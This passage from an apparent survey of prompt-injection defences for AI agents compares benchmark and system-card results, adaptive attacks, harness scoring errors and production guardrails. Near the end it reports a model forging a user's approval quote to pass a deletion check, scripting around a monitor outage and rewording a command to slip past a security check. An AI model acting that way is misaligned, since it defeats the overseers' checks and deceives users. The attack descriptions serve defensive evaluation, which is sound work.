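Results also depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked on their simple test agent and retried them in Claude Code and Codex with the same models. Only 102 of 456 worked again. This figure measures how well individual attacks transfer rather than how secure the products are, because the study did not look for attacks that work only in those products.

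### Adaptive tests

The comparisons above all used fixed attacks. The October 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which broke most of the 12 published defences tested, though success rates varied. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the rate was above 95% against spotlighting and repeating the user's request, above 90% against Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 96% against Meta SecAlign. Human attackers reached 100%. These defences all work on the text or the model, so the results don't establish how well a monitor outside the model would resist these attacks.

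Ji and colleagues made a modest attempt to find out. They designed attacks around the weaknesses in their failure logs and tried them on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Tool filter | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| LlamaFirewall | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Task Shield | 2.1% | 5.4% |

The attacks succeeded two to five times as often, but their success rates stayed low. Unlike Nasr and colleagues, Ji and colleagues did not optimise the attacks against each defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

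In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an adaptive test of Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They ran the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments three times. The utility figures are for tasks under attack.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
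| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped, but with it the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The low figure for the adaptive attack is inconclusive, because the test used one weak model and one handwritten template that was probably a poor attack. The researchers also did not try an attack that uses only actions Progent permits, such as a payment to a fraudulent account under a rule that doesn't restrict the payee. They work for LaunchSafe, which sells security tools built on the same principle as Progent. They disclose all of this and call the result preliminary.

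*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) offers a stronger comparison. It converts ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, so the tasks can keep pace with what agents can do. One model examines a successful run of each task, finds text that an outsider could have written and chooses a goal for the attacker. A second model, which can be told which defence is in place, then revises the attack over up to 12 rounds.

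MetaPI also limits what counts as an attack. A supplier is entitled to set the amount on its own bill, so a changed amount there is ordinary data, even if it is dishonest. If the sender of an unrelated email gets the agent to pay a different amount, that is an injection. This makes the test fairer, because defences can't be expected to determine what a supplier should have charged. However, the score doesn't measure protection against invoice fraud by the supplier.

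The table gives results on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and VitaBench, which simulates customer service. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, except with Meta SecAlign, which is a Llama model.

| Defence | Attack success, AppWorld | Benign utility, AppWorld | Attack success, VitaBench | Benign utility, VitaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 45.9% | 96.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 20.8% | 73.6% | 24.7% | 88.8% |
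| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% | 20.0% | 92.6% |
| DataSentinel (a trained detector) | 41.7% | 77.1% | 43.5% | 92.5% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4% | 78.0% | 43.5% | 90.5% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 65.1% | 25.9% | 88.5% |
| DRIFT | 22.9% | 70.5% | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2.1% | 22.9% | 11.8% | 13.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 33.7% | Incompatible | Incompatible |

No defence combined strong security with high usefulness. PromptArmor, which had made almost no errors in its developers' tests on AgentDojo, barely reduced successful attacks on VitaBench. Two simple changes to the prompt beat all three detectors on both benchmarks but still let through at least a fifth of attacks. The same two methods had failed more than 95% of the time against attacks by Nasr and colleagues, so attackers can succeed far more often than one attacking model did in 12 rounds.

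CaMeL's usefulness again depended on the tasks. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, it completed about three-quarters as many tasks as the undefended agent. On AppWorld, it completed about two-fifths as many, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that MetaPI also covers, it completed none.

Attacks that altered an action the agent was already going to take, for example by changing the amount of a payment, succeeded more often than attacks that added a new action. This fits the AgentPI results. The AppWorld figures come from only about 50 attacks, so differences of a few points mean little. Wang, Xiang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent requests the harmful call, even if the call never runs, which could understate the value of a defence that blocks calls just before they run.

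The number of attempts matters as much as the attack method. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tests models but does not compare added defences. Against the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, 13% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 34% succeeded at the largest budget.

### How a test harness can fail silently

A test harness is the software that places the attack, starts the agent and scores the outcome. An error in any of these steps may produce a believable but wrong score without any warning. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited one harness and found four such errors.

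1. The harness didn't deliver most of the attacks. It recognised only four descriptions of where to put the injected text and silently skipped the rest. As a result, 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent, though all 43 counted as trials.
2. It scored attacks by the name of the tool. If the attacker wanted a database query and the user's task also needed one, a correct query counted as a successful attack.
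3. It blamed the defence for unrelated failures. When a task failed because a file was missing or the model couldn't call tools, the harness recorded that the defence had wrongly blocked it. Even the agent with no defence had a high rate of wrongful blocking.
4. It saved only the final percentages, so nobody could find the other three faults from the results.

Some of these errors make a defence look better and others make it look worse. Suppose a harness delivers a share $d$ of its attacks, and a share $s$ of the delivered ones succeed. If undelivered attacks count as failures, the reported rate is

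$$\text{reported attack success}=d\,s$$

If only 4 of 43 attacks were delivered and 2 succeeded, a harness that divides by all 43 would report a success rate of 4.7% instead of 50%. Scoring by tool name inflates the rate instead. If the user asks the agent to pay the electricity bill and the attacker wants a payment to another account, a harness that checks only whether send_money ran will count the correct payment as a successful attack.

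Shaw measured the scoring error by applying two rules to the same 258 recorded runs. The rule that checked only the tool name counted 21.7% of the attacks as successful, while the rule that also checked the arguments counted 1.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the audited harness had given an attack success rate of 62.8%, and a corrected harness gave 0%. The model had read the injected text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it. This shows that the earlier figure was wrong, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the attacks were static. Shaw is a single researcher who audited one unnamed benchmark, and nobody knows how common these faults are elsewhere.

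The comparative studies have similar problems, which they mostly disclose. CaMeL's results in MetaPI partly reflect difficulty delivering the attacks to it, so its 0% on AppWorld is weaker evidence than it looks. In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models, at 3.2%, because many runs hit a spending limit and stopped early. The results don't distinguish runs that stopped before the agent read the injection from runs in which the agent resisted it.

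The model that judges whether an attack succeeded can also be wrong. INFUSE's main scores come from GPT-4o-mini, which reads a record of each run and makes that decision. Three people also labelled a sample of the runs. GPT-4o-mini missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they agreed that the agent had complied, while a majority vote of three models from different companies caught about 95%.

Adaptive tests have their own weakness, because the attacking program may never find a successful attack to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting injections, describes testing the trained models with a program that learns from its successes. The program had no successes against most combinations of model and defence. *RAISED* rightly does not count this as robustness, since the same program might do well with a better starting point.

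A harness can catch many of these errors before a test begins. Shaw's won't run if it can't find where the injected text should go, if the user's task would never lead the agent to read that text, or if the agent lacks the files it needs. It also saves every tool call with its arguments, so others can rescore the results and scorers don't have to rely on the agent's final answer. In Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of 43 attacks succeeded, and a scorer that read only the final answer would have missed it because the agent just told the user that the task was complete.

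Even with a correct harness, a test needs enough attacks to distinguish two defences. Shaw calculates that a test needs 62 attacks per defence for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 60% to 35%. Many of the defences in these comparisons differ by much less, and detecting those differences takes far more attacks. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one of Shaw's defences stopped the only attack of 43 that had succeeded and two did not, but a single attack is no basis for choosing between them.

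## Evaluation of defences in production

Benchmark testers plant the attacks themselves, so they can count how many succeed, but a bank with a live assistant doesn't know which bills contain injected instructions. The bank also needs to know things that most benchmarks leave out, such as how many genuine customers a defence turns away each day, how long it delays the others, and what happens when an attacker tries a hundred times or part of the defence fails.

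Live traffic is a good source of evidence on false alarms, because nearly every message is harmless and staff can review a sample of the blocked ones. Missed attacks are much harder to measure from live traffic because they are so rare. If one message in 10,000 is an attack and a guardrail misses a tenth of these, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 approved messages to find one miss. Estimates of missed attacks therefore usually depend on attacks that testers plant, even when the other figures come from real use.

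### A guardrail in use at Uber

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a guardrail that the ride-hailing company Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. Each agent has a written list of the kinds of request it should handle and the kinds of reply it should give. A language model checks the user's message against the list and outputs "allow" or "block". If the message passes, the agent handles it, and the same model then checks the final reply.

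Both checks hold up the conversation, so Uber set a limit of 100 milliseconds per check, which 90% of checks have to meet. Commercial models could not meet it consistently over the network. Pal and colleagues compared five open models on legitimate requests and attacks for one production agent:

| Model | Legitimate requests approved | Generic attacks approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 11% | 81 ms |
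| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 15% | 95 ms |

Uber chose the model that let through the most attacks, which a benchmark that ranked the models only by attacks stopped would have put last. The choice makes sense for a service with many customers. At a million legitimate messages a day, a guardrail that approves 99% of them blocks 10,000, while one that approves 93% blocks 70,000.

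In production, Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2%. With improved serving software, 90% of checks took about 60 milliseconds or less on one processor, excluding network delays. The false-block rate is consistent with the test results in the table. The false-allow rate is harder to interpret, because the same model approved 15% of generic attacks in that test and Pal and colleagues don't report how many real attacks the production figure is based on. The guardrail also rejects messages that exceed a length limit, which make up 2.1% of production traffic. If customers receive those rejections as refusals, the length limit causes more refusals than the model's false blocks do.

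Uber's method of finding errors is useful to other operators. A new policy first runs in "shadow mode", in which it judges live messages but its decisions have no effect. A stronger model labels a sample of messages without seeing the guardrail's decisions, and reviewers then settle disagreements between the two and check some of the agreements. Pal and colleagues warn that neither the share of messages a guardrail blocks nor its agreement with the policy already in force is by itself a measure of its error rate.

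Persona Guardrail would do little to protect a customer whose bill contains injected instructions. Pal and colleagues assume that the attacker is the user and exclude indirect injection from their threat model. The guardrail would approve the customer's request to pay the bill and the agent's reply that the payment had gone through, but it would not check the tool call that sent the money.

### What developers report in system cards

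AI developers publish test results for new models in system cards. They run these tests before release, so the results don't come from real use, but some tests include the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic reports five tests of indirect injection in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran the first test and supplied Shade, the automated attacker used in the next three.

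| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | Attacks from public contests | Up to 15 | 0.1% after one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same scenarios | A stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87%, 38 scenarios | 12.80%, 36 scenarios |
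| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Shade | 200 | 0.07%, 2 scenarios | 0.07%, 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Professional testers' attacks, developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |

The safeguards in the last column are probes that check tool results. The browsing test also includes the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode.

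The two coding tests use the same scenarios and the same number of attempts, so they isolate the effect of a better attacker. These are the shares of successful attempts on four models that reasoned in writing before they acted:

| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
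| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older version of the Shade attacker, but less safe against the stronger version, which succeeds against Opus 5 about 34 times as often as the older one. Anthropic notes that both versions trained on the test scenarios, an advantage real attackers usually lack, and treats the stronger version as a stress test. "Stress test" is a fair description, but a bank can't assume that its attackers will be closer to the older version.

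The results also suggest that a safeguard against cyberattack misuse made prompt injection easier, a problem that testing the model alone would miss. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for requests related to cyberattacks and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The two groups of requests may differ in difficulty because the classifier decides which model gets each one, and falling back to Opus 4.8 made no difference in the mixed tasks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

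Scores also change when the test changes. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 in the mixed tasks succeeded within 15 attempts. The figure for the same model in the September card is 4.8%. By then, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, which probably accounts for much of the increase.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5.1's successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

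Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. The news site VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered injection in one section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to other services. The result is a robustness score, where higher is better, but it can't be compared with Shade's results because the test is static. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also has a section on injection. In Anthropic's account of the mixed tasks, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

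### One attempt and a hundred

A single success rate can mislead because it depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to coding agents, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a Gray Swan benchmark and does not mention coding. Anthropic's model card lists a Gray Swan benchmark for tool use separately from its coding tests, so the figures may describe tool use in general.

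If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.047$, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, and the gap is widest at a hundred attempts. The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Let $p_i$ be the chance of success per attempt on target $i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over $n$ targets. Then

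$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

For more than one attempt, the two sides are equal only if all the targets are equally hard to compromise. Otherwise, many attempts go to targets that attackers have already compromised or can rarely compromise.

A very simple model comes close to the published figures. Suppose 37% of targets never fall and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success:

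| Attempts | Measured | All targets equally hard | 37% never fall, 7.5% chance on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Three figures aren't enough to establish that the targets fall into two such groups, and some of the apparently safe ones might be compromised after a thousand attempts. But the example shows the problem with an average, since the 4.7% rate describes neither group. An attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about nine attempts on a vulnerable target, but fails on the others even after a hundred. A bank needs to know which of its tasks are vulnerable, so results for individual scenarios are more useful to it than the overall rate.

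The coding tests of Fable 5.1 show the same pattern. At a 9.26% chance of success per attempt, 200 independent attempts would break practically every scenario, yet nine of the 40 held. The probes also look weaker when results are counted by scenario instead of by attempt, because a filter of this kind slows a persistent attacker down but often fails to keep the attacker out. The probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters against both versions of Shade, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 31 to 18 with the older version and from 38 to 36 with the stronger one.

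VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single prompt injection attempts succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded, so the setting made more difference than the safeguards.

Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get 200 attempts, because each failure makes detection more likely. This holds for attacks on one well-monitored target, and is a good reason to raise an alarm after a few blocked attempts. However, a fraudster can send the same poisoned bill to a thousand customers, and if they use different banks, each bank sees only a few attempts. The attacker can also practise on their own account first.

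### Public contests

Contests draw attacks from people with varied ideas, whereas an automated attacker may keep trying similar attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public contest in indirect prompt injection. The team came from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and US government institutes that test AI.

In Gray Swan's contests, participants write injections against leading models and try to cause irreversible harm, such as the theft of private data or an unintended payment. Gray Swan then removes duplicates and keeps the attacks that also work on other models. The version Anthropic used in September had 1,804 attacks. This selection makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of entries, but the attacks no longer adapt to the model under test.

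Models that were targeted in a contest tend to score worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targeted, which makes the comparison between models fairer. However, a serious attacker would find out which model a bank uses and tailor the attack to it, so contest results for the targeted models would be a better guide to the bank's risk.

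### Attacks and accidents in ordinary use

A success rate has to be combined with the number of attacks that arrive. If agents read $N$ tool results a day, a share $r$ of them is malicious and each malicious result succeeds with probability $a$, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$N\,r\,a$$

A defence that blocks every attack in testing may still let some through at scale. None of the 1,100 browsing attempts on Fable 5.1 with auto mode on succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%. At that upper limit, a company whose agents read a million results a day, one in 10,000 of them malicious, would see about 100 successful attacks a year. If one in 100 were malicious, it would see about 10,000. The real number should be lower, because most injections in circulation are probably cruder than the professional testers'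 attacks.

The share of real-world text that is malicious therefore matters as much as the quality of the defence. The estimates that Kale and Vishwanath cite are for résumés and web pages, which are poor stand-ins for bills, where one successful injection can pay the attacker directly. A bank would have to measure the share in its own incoming documents, and if it used a detector's alarm count, it would have to correct for false alarms and misses.

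Real use also uncovers failures that involve no attacker. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude, and in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses it found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions to complete a task. In one case, the model made up a quotation from the user to satisfy a check that required the user's explicit approval for deletions. In another, the classifier behind auto mode was down, and a near-final version of the model wrote a script to get around future outages. In a third, a faulty security check was blocking every version-control command. The model reworded a command so that the check wouldn't recognise it, but auto mode blocked it.

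These cases matter for injection because a hijacked agent could use the same methods. A user's approval of a payment has to go directly to the monitor, through a channel the agent can't write to. Otherwise the agent can forge it, whether to follow an attacker's instructions or to finish a task. The software also needs a fixed response to an outage, which for payments is safest as a refusal. Benchmarks seldom test either requirement because they assume every part of the defence is working.

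### Whether anyone expects a complete solution

Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder dates this admission to December, the same month in which David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that injection may never be completely mitigated. Narisetty and colleagues also cite a warning from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that a guardrail model is itself open to injection, so adding another model can't remove the weakness.

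The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, and its headline suggests that prompt injection may be solved for browsers. Progress on browser agents has been fast. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Fable 5.1, on a different set of scenarios, the corresponding figures were 2.64% and 0%.

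Both positions can be right, because a developer can bring the success rate of known attacks close to zero without being able to promise that no other attack will work. The browsing attacks used on Fable 5.1 came from tests on an older model, and when Gray Swan improved its attacker for coding, a model that had resisted more than 97% of attempts resisted fewer than 10%. The evidence supports the view of OpenAI and the National Cyber Security Centre that protection cannot be guaranteed, but it gives no reason to think that everyday risk cannot be reduced further.

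### Where production figures are missing

Operators have published some results from real use, but few of them concern attacks:

| Kind of defence | Published figures from real use | What the figures leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails on messages | Uber's error rates and delays | Indirect injection |
| Automatic review of an agent's actions | Anthropic's false alarms on 10,000 real actions | How many real injections the review missed |
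| Sandboxes | Anthropic's 84% cut in permission prompts | How often the sandbox stopped an attack |
| Agent gateways | Alibaba Cloud's speed and choice of tools over eight months | Attacks and wrongly refused calls |

The published evaluations of these defences are based on benchmarks: the reference monitors Progent and FORGE, the data-flow controls CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE, and the sanitisers CausalArmor and AgentSentry. Their developers have measured how many benchmark tasks each defence interrupts, which is a weak guide to how many legitimate payments it would block at a bank in a day.

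A bank could measure that for itself before relying on any of these systems. It could run a monitor in shadow mode on its assistant's real tool calls, as Uber does with new policies, and count the legitimate payments the monitor would have refused. This would not put any customer's payment at risk. To measure how well the monitor resists attack, the bank would still have to hire people to attack it.
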